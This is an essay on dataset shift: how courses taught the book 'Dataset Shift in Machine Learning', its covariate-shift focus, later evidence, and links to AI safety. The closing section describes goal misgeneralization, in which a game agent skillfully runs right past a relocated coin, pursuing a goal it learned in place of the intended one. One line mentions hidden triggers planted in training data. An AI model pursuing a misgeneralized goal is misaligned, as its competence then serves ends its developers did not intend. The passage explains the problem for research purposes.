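The assumption is too pessimistic when nothing deletes features, or when the training set is large enough that the classifier needs no extra protection. In both cases, Globerson and his coauthors recommend setting K to 0, which gives the standard support vector machine. They also concede that real spammers may not know how the filter works. The opponent in their model can delete different features from each example, whereas a dead pixel is missing from every image. They describe a milder version in which the opponent deletes the same K features from all the examples, but solving it means trying every possible set, and the digit images, with 784 pixels each, have more than 10²² sets of ten.

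The assumption is too optimistic in other ways. Spammers also add innocent words and misspell others, which deletion doesn't cover. Deleting a few features can also change the correct answer. Corfield points out that "nineteen" needs to lose only a few sounds before people hear "ninety." The right K therefore depends on how much of an input can disappear before its label changes, which varies by subject.

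## How graduate courses have used the book

Graduate courses rarely assign *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, even when they teach its subject. Among courses with public materials, one at the University of Pennsylvania clearly assigned it in 2019, and one at MIT has cited it in lectures since 2020. At least seven others teach many of the same topics, but their course pages don't mention the book.

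Two of the seven courses are at Stanford. Hashimoto's *ML Under Distribution Shifts* is entirely about distribution shift, and Huang, Li and Smola's *Practical Machine Learning* (2021) has four lectures on it. Two more are at Penn: a course on trustworthy machine learning, with a lecture called *Distribution Shift* (2024), and Eva Dyer's 2026 seminar on time series. The others are Technion's *Seminar on Failures Modes in Machine Learning* (2025), Wagstaff's *Machine Learning Challenges in the Real World* (2023) at Oregon State, and Gokhale's *Robust Machine Learning* at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC).

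| Course | Year | What it used | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn, safe autonomy | 2019 | The book, especially chapters 1, 3 and 8 | Detecting shift while a system is running |
| MIT, machine learning for healthcare | 2020, 2022, 2023, one later | Citations of the book for types of shift, and of chapter 1 for misspecified models | Explaining why clinical models fail at another hospital or a later date |
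| Stanford, distribution shifts | 2023, judging by its calendar | Research papers, two of them by contributors to the book | Preparing students for research on robustness |
| Stanford, practical machine learning | 2021 | Lectures, with a contributor as co-instructor | Handling real data that break standard assumptions |
| Penn, trustworthy machine learning | 2024 | Derivations on slides | Weighting training data and testing for shift |
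| Technion, failure modes | 2025 | Papers presented by students | Surveying how machine learning fails |
| Oregon State, real-world challenges | 2023 | Supplied readings, no required textbook | Finding and fixing problems in a dataset the student picks |
| UMBC, robust machine learning | Undated | Deep learning papers | Explaining failures and ways to reduce them |
| Penn, time series | 2026 | A 2025 survey and earlier research papers | Adapting models across people and devices |

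This is a small and uneven sample. Courses that name the book are the easiest to find, so the table may overstate how many use it. It may also miss some courses, because Hashimoto, Wagstaff and the MIT instructors keep some or all of their materials on Canvas, which is mainly for enrolled students. Technion published its topics before its list of papers, so that list could have included a chapter from the book. No public syllabus from an AI safety course seems to name the book, unless Penn's course on safe autonomy counts as one.

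### Penn: the book as assigned reading

The reading list for the University of Pennsylvania's *Topics in Safe Autonomy* (2019) lists four works under "Data Set Shift". A note beside the book reads "Particularly I.1, II.3, and III.8". These are Storkey's chapter on the kinds of shift, Hein's on selection bias, and Gretton and coauthors' on kernel mean matching. Together they fill 80 of the book's roughly 200 pages of chapters. The course website also hosted the book's full text.

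The note is the best public evidence of which chapters a lecturer wanted students to read, but it doesn't show that they read them. The list is labeled "under construction" and was last updated on February 6, the day after the session on dataset shift, so the note may have been added too late for that session. Three students were each scheduled to summarize a paper in two or three minutes, and the lecturer, James Weimer, was to cover the book.

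His definition of dataset shift matches the one in the preface by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues almost word for word. He takes his three kinds of shift (covariate, prior probability and concept) from the revised scheme of Moreno-Torres and colleagues, whose paper was also on the reading list. He mentions selection bias only as a cause of shift and leaves out Storkey's domain shift and source component shift.

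Weimer explains the three kinds with two monitoring problems. In a hospital, a pulse oximeter and an ECG separately measure a patient's heart rate. The input x is the difference between the two readings, and the label y is 1 if the patient is moving. Movement disturbs the oximeter, so the label causes the input. In a car, x is how far recent accelerometer readings differ from normal, and y is 1 if the readings count as anomalous, so the input determines the label.

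Both problems have the same six training cases. Inputs 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 have label 0, and inputs 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 have label 1. The classifier predicts label 0 when x ≤ 1 and label 1 when x > 1. The next table gives four of his test sets, with the errors calculated from that rule.

| Test inputs with label 0 | Test inputs with label 1 | Errors | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 | 2.4, 2.5, 2.6 | 0 of 6 | Covariate shift (car) |
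| 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 2 of 6 | Covariate shift (car) or concept shift (hospital) |
| 0.35, 0.45, 0.5, 0.55, 0.6 | 2.05 | 0 of 6 | Prior probability shift (hospital) |
| 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 1.95, 2.0, 2.05 | None | 3 of 6 | Concept shift (car) |

The second row is the best one to show a class. The same six numbers are an example of covariate shift in the car and concept shift in the hospital, because the definitions depend on what causes what. Storkey makes the same point at much greater length. The row also shows a problem from the previous section. The training data contain nothing between 0.6 and 1.9, so any threshold in that gap fits them perfectly. A threshold of 0.7 would have made no errors on this test set, but the training data give no reason to choose it over 1.

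In the first row, a detector that monitors the inputs would raise an alarm even though the classifier gets everything right. In the last row, the detector would raise no alarm because the inputs look the same as before, yet half the predictions are wrong. Weimer concludes that detecting shift has "NOTHING" to do with the classifier's performance. This warning is useful but a bit too strong, since the alarm would be justified in the second row.

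Most of the lecture is about detecting shift, the subject the book covers least. Weimer covers standard tests for whether two samples come from the same distribution, then a two-stage detector for systems that run continuously. The first stage fits a model to the training data and checks how far new data differ from its predictions. If the difference passes a threshold, the second stage compares the data from before and after the alarm, using a test that makes fewer assumptions. He also advises against including inputs just because they are available, since each extra input can cause false alarms.

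For prior probability shift, he tells students that they need either some new labels or an assurance that a change in the label frequencies will also change the inputs. The spam pattern in the section on Storkey fails the second condition because it was equally common in spam and other mail. For concept shift, he says they usually need labels. He urges caution with methods that use a classifier's predictions instead, because in a case like the last row of the table, the classifier would go on predicting 1 for inputs near 2.

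Importance weights don't appear in the slides, even though kernel mean matching is one of the three recommended chapters. Learning under shift comes up only as the last of several research ideas. This makes sense for a course on autonomous systems, where warning that a car's sensor is faulty is more urgent than fitting a better model. But the lecture used little of the book's main content.

### MIT: the book as a citation

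Sontag's 2019 MIT lecture, *Robustness to dataset shift*, did not name the book. It covered images altered to fool a classifier and ways to transfer a model to a new setting, such as translating the codes of two hospital record systems into a shared vocabulary. The following year he reorganized the lecture around types of shift. The new version, *Dataset Shift* (2020), reproduces two pages of Storkey's chapter, one with the example of smoking and lung cancer and one with the diagram of domain shift. The second page includes the book's faulty caption, which would need correcting if the slide were reused. Dataset shift was also on a problem set that year.

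Sontag's third type of shift in 2020 was "label shift", which he defined as a change in p(y|x) because labels take on a new meaning. The slide cites the book, but the book has no such type, and most researchers use the term for a change in p(y) alone. His example was diabetes, whose diagnostic threshold for fasting blood glucose fell from 140 to 126 milligrams per deciliter in 1997. A patient at 130 therefore went from healthy to diabetic without any change in the body, which is an example of concept shift.

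The name matters because the usual correction for label shift would fail here. That correction assumes diabetics look the same as before and only their number has changed. But after 1997, diabetics include people with readings from 126 to 139, who didn't count as diabetic before.

In 2022, Sontag gave the standard definition of label shift, using a change in how common a disease is as the example. Kellis took over the slides in 2023 and, in *Dataset Shift*, kept that definition on one slide. On another he returned to the old meaning, writing "label shift" next to a note that diabetes now means something different, so students who saw both slides could reasonably have been confused.

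The 2022 and 2023 versions cite the book as a whole only for domain shift. Their example is the change from ICD-9 to ICD-10, two editions of the code system that hospitals use to record diagnoses. In Storkey's terms, the patient's condition is the hidden x₀, the code is the recorded x, and the new edition changed the map from x₀ to x. MIT's diagram makes a small addition to Storkey's, a variable for the domain (the hospital or period the data come from) with an arrow to the recorded inputs. This lets the lecturer treat moving a model between hospitals as one more cause in the graph.

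The example is good because it shows a limit of Storkey's remedy of undoing the map. The codes don't correspond one to one, so translating them can lose information. In 2020 Sontag had called the same event covariate shift, or domain shift if one translates the new codes into old ones. He also used it to show that weighting can't work when no old record contains a new code. The later slides suggest translating both systems into a common vocabulary or dropping inputs that don't carry over.

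The MIT lectures also borrow Storkey's picture of a straight line fitted to a curve, but draw nearly the opposite lesson from it. Storkey uses the picture to argue that weighting saves computation but doesn't correct a modeling error. In the lectures, the next slides show the line moving to where it should be once the training points are weighted.

Before the picture, the slides present a theorem that covariate shift is harmless to a flexible enough method if unlimited training data cover all the test inputs. This is close to Hein's argument in chapter 3, though the slides don't cite him. In 2020 the next line was "But we might not have infinite data!", which Sontag had changed to "We never have infinite data!" by 2022. In a few slides, students get the book's main disagreement, resolved in favor of Shimodaira's side.

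Much of MIT's lecture, like Penn's, is about detecting shift. One method, from later work by Gretton and others, measures the distance between the average kernel features of two samples. This distance is essentially the quantity that kernel mean matching minimizes in chapter 8, with every weight set to 1. Another method trains a classifier to tell old data from new. In wound treatment records, such a classifier separated 2013 from earlier years with an AUC of 0.98, so the data had clearly changed.

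A second plot on that slide shows that a model trained on recent data still worked a few months later. According to the original text on the slide, a model trained on the first part of 2013 predicted healing in the last part with an AUC of 0.863. The plot's title is also about predicting delayed healing, but its caption mistakenly describes a classifier that separates the first two thirds of the year from the last third, which would make the plot evidence of a large shift within 2013.

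In 2022, Sontag and Nayan scheduled dataset shift as the last lecture of the causal inference unit in *Machine Learning for Healthcare*, and Szolovits and Kellis kept it there in 2023. Neither schedule lists a reading from the book for that day.

The causal graphs are most useful when the lecture turns to finding features that carry over between hospitals, the book's theme of projections. If the hospital affects only some of the inputs, one can look for features whose distribution is the same everywhere. If it affects all of them, that goal no longer makes sense, and one should instead look for features that predict the label equally well everywhere. Corfield's chapter contains an early form of this distinction, but it is clearer in the slides, which include a graph for each case.

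An undated later version by Sontag keeps both citations and adds "dropsy", an old diagnosis for swelling that doctors used more or less as a synonym for heart failure. Storkey's six kinds of dataset shift don't cover a label that falls out of use, as this one did.

Storkey's chapter is the only one with signs of use in more than one place. Besides its use at Penn and MIT, Raj's *When Training and Test Sets are Different* is a full slide presentation of the chapter, covering all six kinds of dataset shift and Storkey's contrast between Gaussian processes and support vector machines. The slides give no course or date, but they look like a seminar talk. Raj captions the weighted line "Less computation but not global" and the chain of short lines "Global but wasteful", which is a fair summary of Storkey's argument. He leaves out the three subtypes of source component shift and the long Gaussian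 process model near the end, as a lecturer with one session could reasonably do.

### Courses that start from other texts

Of the courses that don't use the book, Hashimoto's at Stanford comes closest to covering its material. He opens with his own taxonomy of shifts. An early session pairs Shimodaira's 2000 paper on weighting with *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, which addresses the problem Storkey calls prior probability shift. The course then turns to *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, which gives a fuller account of the theory in Ben-David's chapter. Later sessions treat robustness as a game between the model and nature, much as Globerson and his coauthors do in chapter 10. Students thus meet many of the book's ideas in research papers, but the reading list doesn't include the argument between contributors in chapter 11.

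The page for Huang, Li and Smola's course doesn't name the book, although Smola coauthored chapters 8 and 10. The course has a part called "Broken Assumptions", with two lectures on covariate shift, one on label shift and one on data points that depend on one another. The second lecture includes adversarial data and invariants, which are close to the subject of chapter 10. One reason for the omission may be that the assignments ask students to write code for real problems, and the book has neither exercises nor code.

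Penn's 2024 lecture computes importance weights from a classifier that distinguishes training inputs from test inputs, using the same formula as chapter 9. Its position on whether flexible models make weights unnecessary is the same as Shimodaira's: a correctly specified linear model does not need them, but correct specification "rarely holds in practice."

The lecture then reuses the classifier as a test for shift. If the two samples come from the same distribution, the classifier can only guess, so its number of correct answers on held-out inputs follows a binomial distribution with probability one half. With 100 held-out inputs, it must get at least 59 right to keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%. In the slides, the detector reports a shift when the accuracy is at least ½ + ε, but the calculation of the false alarm rate mistakenly uses ε as the threshold. With 100 inputs and a 5%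 limit, the detector would then need an accuracy of more than 100%, so it would never report a shift.

UMBC's course starts with later work. The first paper on Gokhale's list, from 2015, adapts a neural network by training it to produce similar features in both domains. The course's *Domain Adaptation* slides cite Ben-David and colleagues for the theory, so the course is again connected to the book through a contributor's paper. The course then covers images that belong to none of the training classes, hidden triggers planted in training data, and removing what a model has learned.

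Dyer's students begin with a 2025 survey of out-of-distribution data and then discuss the kernel test by Gretton and others, which MIT also teaches. At Technion, two students each present a paper for 45 minutes every week, and two others give short critiques. Technion's topics include covariate shift and performative prediction, where a model's predictions change the data it later receives. Wagstaff's list at Oregon State includes class imbalance, sampling bias and domain shift, which are close to three of Storkey's six kinds of dataset shift. Her students look for these problems in a dataset they choose.

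Lecturers who want a textbook now have newer options. The overview lecture for a course on robust machine learning at CISPA, a German research center for information security, recommends three chapters of Kush Varshney's *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022).

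## What the book presents as the core problem, and how that has held up

Most of the methods in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* use the difference between training and test inputs to correct what a model learns from the training set. They are designed for a labeled training set and an unlabeled test set that share the same fixed list of features and the same p(y|x).

In their preface, Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues introduce covariate shift as a simpler case of dataset shift. Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer define it formally near the start of chapter 9, and chapters 6 to 8 work on essentially the same problem. The part of the book about algorithms for covariate shift runs from page 85 to page 197, which is 113 of the 206 pages before the bibliography, so a reader who judged by page count would think covariate shift was the core problem.

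In chapter 9's version of the problem, the goal is to label the test inputs already at hand, and Bickel and his coauthors remark that one could even discard the classifier afterwards. That suits a one-off job such as sorting an archive, but a spam filter has to keep working on future mail, so its developers would have to collect new inputs and repeat the correction as the mail changes.

Some chapters pose other problems. Hein lets selection depend on the label, Hansen gives his learner ten labeled examples from the new distribution, and Globerson and his coauthors prepare for an opponent instead of a particular test set. Corfield and Ben-David let the features change.

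### Storkey's doubts

Storkey isn't convinced that this is the right question. He insists on checking a model against some test labels. The main exception is a single future prediction, such as a pollster's election forecast, where the votes arrive too late to help. He also wants the check to include a model that assumes no shift, unless a particular shift is certain. A method that allows for shift is more flexible and can fit noise, so it may do worse than an ordinary model when nothing has changed.

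At the end of the chapter, Storkey describes dataset shift as a case of transfer learning, the study of how to carry information from several earlier settings into a new one. In dataset shift there are only two settings, and one has no labels. Since data are now abundant, he asks whether "a single training dataset, as well as a single unlabeled test dataset" is the best way to express a problem. A company with labeled records from 20 hospitals, for example, can measure how much p(y|x) varies among them before it sells its model to another. With one labeled hospital and one unlabeled one, it would have to assume how much p(y|x) differs between them. The methods in part III mostly use only these two datasets.

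### What later readers seem to have taken from it

It is harder to tell what people learned from the book than what is in it. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) refers readers to it for more depth, then begins its own list of shifts with covariate shift, the "most classical and straightforward" type. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a widely read research agenda, cites the book when it explains importance weighting. Both papers seem to treat the book as a reference on covariate shift.

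The course materials suggest the opposite, since lecturers have used Storkey's chapter most, and it teaches that there are many kinds of shift. Nobody seems to have asked students what they remember, so any claim about how the book shaped their thinking is mostly inference.

*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) says that the wider field did concentrate on covariate shift. The book may have had little to do with that, since Shimodaira's paper was already eight years old when the book appeared. Covariate shift also attracts theorists because it has a simple correction that needs no new labels.

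### How to split a drop in performance

Whether the field chose well depends on how often p(y|x) stays the same. When a model does worse in a new place, researchers with labels from both places can divide the drop into the parts due to changes in the inputs and in p(y|x).

The filter from the first section flags every email with a link. As before, the share of emails with a link rises from 40% to 70%, but this time the chance that an email without a link is spam also rises, from 10% to 20%. The filter's error rises from 14% to 20%, and the question is how much of that six-point increase to attribute to each change.

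*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) introduced a method that compares the two values of p(y|x) on a shared distribution, made up of inputs that are reasonably common in both places. One choice is a density proportional to

p_tr(x) p_te(x) / (p_tr(x) + p_te(x)).

In the example, 56% of the emails in this shared mix have a link. The calculation then has three steps:

1. With the old spam rates, the filter's error on the shared mix is 0.56 × 20% + 0.44 × 10% = 15.6%. That is 1.6 points more than on the old mail, and the cause is the change in inputs.
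2. With the new spam rates, the error on the same mix is 20%. The extra 4.4 points come from the change in p(y|x).
3. Moving from the shared mix to the new mail leaves the error at 20%, so this second change in inputs adds nothing.

The change in p(y|x) therefore accounts for 73% of the drop. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses a formula with no shared mix. It changes the inputs first, which raises the error from 14% to 17%, and then p(y|x), which raises it to 20%. By that formula, the change in p(y|x) accounts for 50% of the drop.

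Both calculations are correct. The results differ because only emails without a link became riskier, and those emails make up 44% of the shared mix but 30% of the new mail. Such percentages depend partly on a convention, so small differences between them mean little.

One advantage of the shared mix is that it requires no claim about p(y|x) for inputs that occur only in the new place. The method attributes errors on those inputs to the change in inputs, which if anything favors the covariate shift view.

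### What real shifts look like

The best-known measurements are unfavorable to the book's standard problem. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied tabular data, in which each case is a row of recorded facts. Using five datasets from the US census and traffic records, they trained models on one state, city or year and tested them on another. Their seven main settings cover 169 pairs of training and test distributions. For each pair, they used the shared-mix method and a well-tuned XGBoost model, a standard type of model that combines many decision trees, to break down the drop in accuracy.

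In 87.2% of the pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, changed p(y|x) accounted for over half the drop. The paper's introduction gives 80% for what appears to be the same quantity. The table shows one example from each setting. The last column shows how well a straight line predicts test accuracy from training-domain accuracy, across 22 algorithms with up to 200 configurations each.

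| Prediction task | Training → test | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to p(y\|x) | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Residential mobility | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health coverage | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
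| Public health coverage | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The researchers made the last row themselves because their natural examples contained too little covariate shift to study. They drew 80% of the training data from people of about 25 or younger and reversed the proportions for the test data. They picked the other rows to show a range of shifts, so the table is not a representative sample.

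The last column matters for choosing a model. When mainly the inputs changed, the models that did best on the training distribution also tended to do best on the shifted data. When p(y|x) changed more, accuracy on the training distribution was a poor guide to performance after the shift.

Liu and colleagues attribute the changes in p(y|x) to missing features. A census record doesn't describe the local economy, so the same education and occupation go with different incomes in California and Puerto Rico. In Storkey's terms, this is close to source component shift, with the place as the unrecorded source. If the records included the right economic facts, p(y|x) might stay the same, and the shift would become covariate shift. Whether a problem counts as covariate shift therefore depends on which features the dataset includes.

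The result is also limited to large drops in the accuracy of a flexible model. Covariate shift does little harm to such a model when it has enough data across the input space, so many covariate shifts may have been present without causing a drop of 8 points. The study is therefore good evidence that changes in p(y|x) cause most of the serious failures on such data, but weaker evidence about which kind of shift is more common.

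The covariate shift view held up better on older benchmarks. Liu and colleagues trained models on the largest demographic group in each of five popular datasets and tested them on the smallest. The error was only slightly higher than the lowest they could get by training on the smallest group directly, which suggests that p(y|x) was much the same in both groups.

They also expect covariate shift to be more typical of images and text, because the pixels or words usually contain most of the information needed to determine the label. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which examines 7,650 shifts between places in census data, gives the similar reason that people label pictures consistently. This is plausible for recognizing objects but less convincing for tasks such as judging whether a comment is offensive, where people in different places may label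 the same words differently.

In its August 2025 version, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) expands the team's study to eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Changes in p(y|x) are still the most prevalent. Methods designed for the worst case among distributions near the training distribution did no better than ordinary ones, and the choice of model family and its settings mattered more than how the researchers defined "near." In the 2023 experiments, a small labeled sample from the test distribution helped a lot, as Storkey would have predicted.

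### Newer evidence, including some for the covariate shift view

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* estimates concept shift by pairing training inputs with test inputs so that the total distance within pairs is small, then averaging the label differences across pairs.

Its main example is a public contest to predict the temperature at which enzymes lose their structure. The researchers trained a small network on 60 enzyme families and tested it on 120 others. Thousands of contestants had found that their models failed to generalize, which the researchers attribute mainly to a large concept shift between families. This may be slightly overstated, because their estimate compares individual labels and so also counts random measurement noise as concept shift. The researchers do prove an upper limit on this effect.

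The most interesting support for covariate shift comes from the social sciences. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) used 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same psychology experiments, testing 25 hypotheses. For each pair of sites, they tried to predict one site's result from the other's, correcting for recorded differences in age, gender, education, income and political views.

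With the standard correction, intervals that should have contained the second site's result 95% of the time did so less often, and sometimes less often than uncorrected intervals. The sites differed in something other than the recorded characteristics.

But the size of the recorded shift turned out to be informative. Jin and colleagues measured it by

√[ (1/L) Σₗ (difference in the mean of xₗ)² / (variance of xₗ) ],

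where L is the number of recorded characteristics. If every characteristic differs by 0.2 standard deviations between two sites, the measure is 0.2. They measured the conditional shift in a similar way, as the average change in the part of the result that the recorded characteristics don't explain, divided by that part's standard deviation. In most comparisons the conditional shift was the smaller of the two. A researcher who can see a covariate shift of 0.2 can then allow for an unseen shift of up to about 0.2, and the resulting intervals were both reliable and fairly short.

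This replaces the book's assumption that p(y|x) stays fixed with the more believable assumption that it shifts no more than the inputs do. Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which many small accidents affect both recorded and unrecorded characteristics. They warn against using it after a systematic change, such as when one site recruits students and another only middle-aged people. The pattern would also fail if an opponent, such as a spammer, were involved.

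*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (2026), a study of intensive care in Poland, found a mild shift. Between 2010 and 2020, the number of participating units fell from 29 to 15 and the mix of patients changed markedly. A model tested on a period outside its training data still ranked patients by risk as well as before, but it overpredicted mortality by about four percentage points in the last fifth of the data. This isn't quite covariate shift, because a correct and unchanged p(y|x) would give the right number of deaths for any mix of patients. But most of the relationship between x and y had survived, and a modest number of recent outcomes would be enough to correct the overall level of predicted risk.

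*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) labels four of eight business prediction tasks as mainly covariate shift, including one where accuracy fell by 8.7 points. It labels the other four as a mixture of covariate and concept shift, and these are the tasks where accuracy rose most, by between 7.6 and 63.4 points. Either kind of shift can change accuracy, so these labels are weak evidence about whether p(y|x) changed.

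*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) has a similar weakness. It gives lenders a procedure for finding out why a credit score has become worse at separating good borrowers from bad ones. The lender first checks how much of the decline a changed mix of applicants explains, then how much covariate shift explains, and attributes the rest to concept drift, a change in how applicants' characteristics relate to repayment. But badly estimated importance weights would also leave part of the decline unexplained, and the lender would wrongly attribute that part to concept drift.

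An average across all patients can also misrepresent how a shift affects each group. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), when a clinical model moved from community hospitals to academic ones, its AUC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older. For younger patients, the AUC rose by 0.07, but a second measure, which gives more weight to finding rare cases, fell by 0.26.

### When the network builds its own features

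In the standard problem, x is a fixed list of features. A deep network computes its own description of each input, and this can change the kind of shift.

Suppose a network learns to tell cows from camels in photographs, with equal numbers of each. In training, 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. In the test photographs, half of each kind stand on grass. The animal is visible in every photograph, so p(y|photograph) stays the same and this is covariate shift. But if the network mainly detects the background, then p(y|x) changes when x is what the network detects, because the chance that an animal on grass is a cow falls from 95% to 50%. The network's accuracy also falls from 95% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

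Researchers call the background a spurious cue because it predicts the label in the training data but not in general. The book contains ideas that apply to this example. Corfield recommends relying on causes, and Ben-David's chapter is about finding a representation in which training and test data look alike. Neither goes into much detail about a learner that picks up the wrong feature by itself, because in 2009 people chose most features by hand.

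In principle, importance weights could help. Cows on sand and camels on grass make up 5% of the training photographs and 50% of the test photographs, so each would get a weight of 10 and each of the others about 0.53. The weighted error of a classifier that used only the background would then be 50%, revealing the problem. But the effect of weights tends to fade in a network that fits its training data exactly, and if the training data contained no cows on sand, there would be no such photographs to weight.

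*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* handles this by measuring both shifts on the network's representation. One experiment used handwritten digits whose colors change between training and test. Two methods that make the representations of different training domains more alike reduced both the estimated limit on the error and the error itself. With photographs and drawings of objects in several styles, the limit was much looser but still rose and fell with the error.

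Teaching has moved in this direction too: Hashimoto's Stanford course gives covariate and label shift only two sessions and spends several on learned representations.

### Unfamiliar inputs, and predictions that change the data

When a test input resembles none of the training examples, weighting can't help, but the corrected classifier will still make a prediction, possibly a confident one. Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer state that the training inputs must cover the test inputs, but they don't offer a way to detect when a single new input falls outside that coverage.

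For an autonomous vehicle, the main difficulty may be encountering kinds of objects that were not among the training labels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) keeps the terms covariate shift and concept shift and adds semantic shift, which usually refers to this problem. A camera system trained by day and used at night faces covariate shift. If it encounters an animal it has no label for, no weighting of the old labels will produce the right one, and the useful response is to slow down or hand over control. Examples of dangerous situations are also expensive or risky to collect, so the training data tends to have gaps where mistakes would do the most harm.

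The standard problem also assumes that the model doesn't affect the test distribution. Globerson and his coauthors are the exception, since they model an opponent who reacts to the classifier. But their game lasts only one round, and the classifier is never retrained.

A model can change its own data even when nobody is trying to defeat it. The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm that scores patients by their risk of serious illness. According to *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025), the share of patients whom it correctly classified as high risk fell from 1.8% to 1.4% over the study period. If doctors give extra care to patients with high scores, and that care keeps some of them well, the algorithm will look wrong because its predictions have changed p(y|x). The figures can't separate this effect from others. Retraining on the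 new outcomes could also lead the model to give low scores to patients who need the extra care.

### Models with vast or undisclosed training data

Users of a large language model usually can't calculate importance weights, because developers rarely publish the full training data. Even a developer who has all of it would find the weights hard to estimate, since a long prompt almost never occurs twice. The model also has more than one training distribution, because it learns first from a huge collection of text, then from examples of good answers, and often from rewards for its own answers. A request for a legal contract in Welsh might be ordinary relative to the text collection but very unusual relative to the examples of good answers.

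"Out of distribution" is therefore an incomplete description of a prompt. It could mean an unfamiliar language or format, an unusual combination of familiar tasks, or a familiar question whose answer has changed since training. For example, an election can change the correct answer to "Who is the prime minister?" while the words remain as common as before. This is concept shift with no change in the input.

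When a recent news article is supplied along with the question, the right answer given both is the same before and after the election, and only the article is new. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for census data, where adding a missing feature can make p(y|x) stable again. Success then depends on the model's ability to read unfamiliar articles. This is closer to the book's standard problem, and language models do it fairly well.

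Pretrained models for tables allow a cleaner test, because the researcher supplies the labeled rows and knows how the test rows differ from them. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared nine such models and found that broad pretraining had not removed the problem. All nine did worse under shift, whatever their pretraining data and method. The gaps ranged from 0.003 to 0.060 depending on the type of shift, and the smallest would hardly matter in practice. Models that did better on ordinary test data also tended to do better on shifted data.

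### From covariate shift to AI safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists five research problems connected with accidents, including robustness to distributional change. In a setting nearly the same as the book's, a model has plenty of labeled data from one distribution and must work on another, with few labels or none. The paper first discusses importance weighting, citing Shimodaira's paper and the book, and notes that the variance of the weights can be very large or infinite unless the two distributions are close. It then presents Storkey's alternative, which is to use a model family that contains the true distribution, but notes that real models are often misspecified. Very expressive models might help, but finite data can only identify fairly simple members of such a family, and the true distribution may be more complex.

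The paper then departs from the book's standard problem by calling the covariate shift assumption very strong and untestable, which is a particular worry for safety because the system could fail silently. (A few test labels would make the assumption testable, but in this setting there may be none.) Other assumptions are easier to check. For example, unlabeled data can contradict the assumption of prior probability shift, as in the spam calculation. The paper also recommends models that specify only part of the distribution, and training on many distributions at once, which is close to what Storkey proposed.

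In the book's main problem, the only measure of success is the error on the test data. The largest addition in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is a second goal. A model should perform well on the new distribution, but it should also detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. The paper gives the example of a cleaning robot that learned in factories and now uses the same harsh materials in an office. If the robot detected that the office was unfamiliar, it could stop and ask, even if it had not learned how to clean one.

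Later work has made the connection more systematic. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) matches particular causes of shift with particular safety problems. In some cases a method for one helps with the other, and in others the paper shows formally that each problem can be converted into the other.

Goal misgeneralization is a safety problem that fits the book's definitions, but the book's methods do not solve it. It occurs when a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) distinguishes this from a system becoming incompetent in a new setting. Goal misgeneralization is more worrying for safety because a capable system with the wrong goal can do more damage than a confused one.

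The survey cites a standard example from Di Langosco and colleagues (2022). They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, still avoiding obstacles skillfully. It had learned to go right, which in training had always led to the coin.

The coin earned the reward in both settings, and only the layout of the levels changed, so by the book's definition this is covariate shift. But let ℓ₁ be the loss of an agent that seeks the coin and ℓ₂ the loss of one that goes right. If both are zero on every training level, then

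Σᵢ wᵢ ℓ₁(i) = Σᵢ wᵢ ℓ₂(i) = 0

for any weights wᵢ. Reweighting can't favor either goal, however accurate the weights are. A more flexible model doesn't help either, since it can represent both goals equally well. Ben-David's thresholds and Goodman's emeralds pose the same difficulty.

A detector for unfamiliar inputs might not flag a level with the coin in the middle, because it looks much like any other level. Labels from the new setting or a few training levels with the coin in different places would quickly resolve the problem. For a more general system, though, the developers would first have to think of the two goals that their training data fail to distinguish, and then build a situation in which those goals lead to different behavior.
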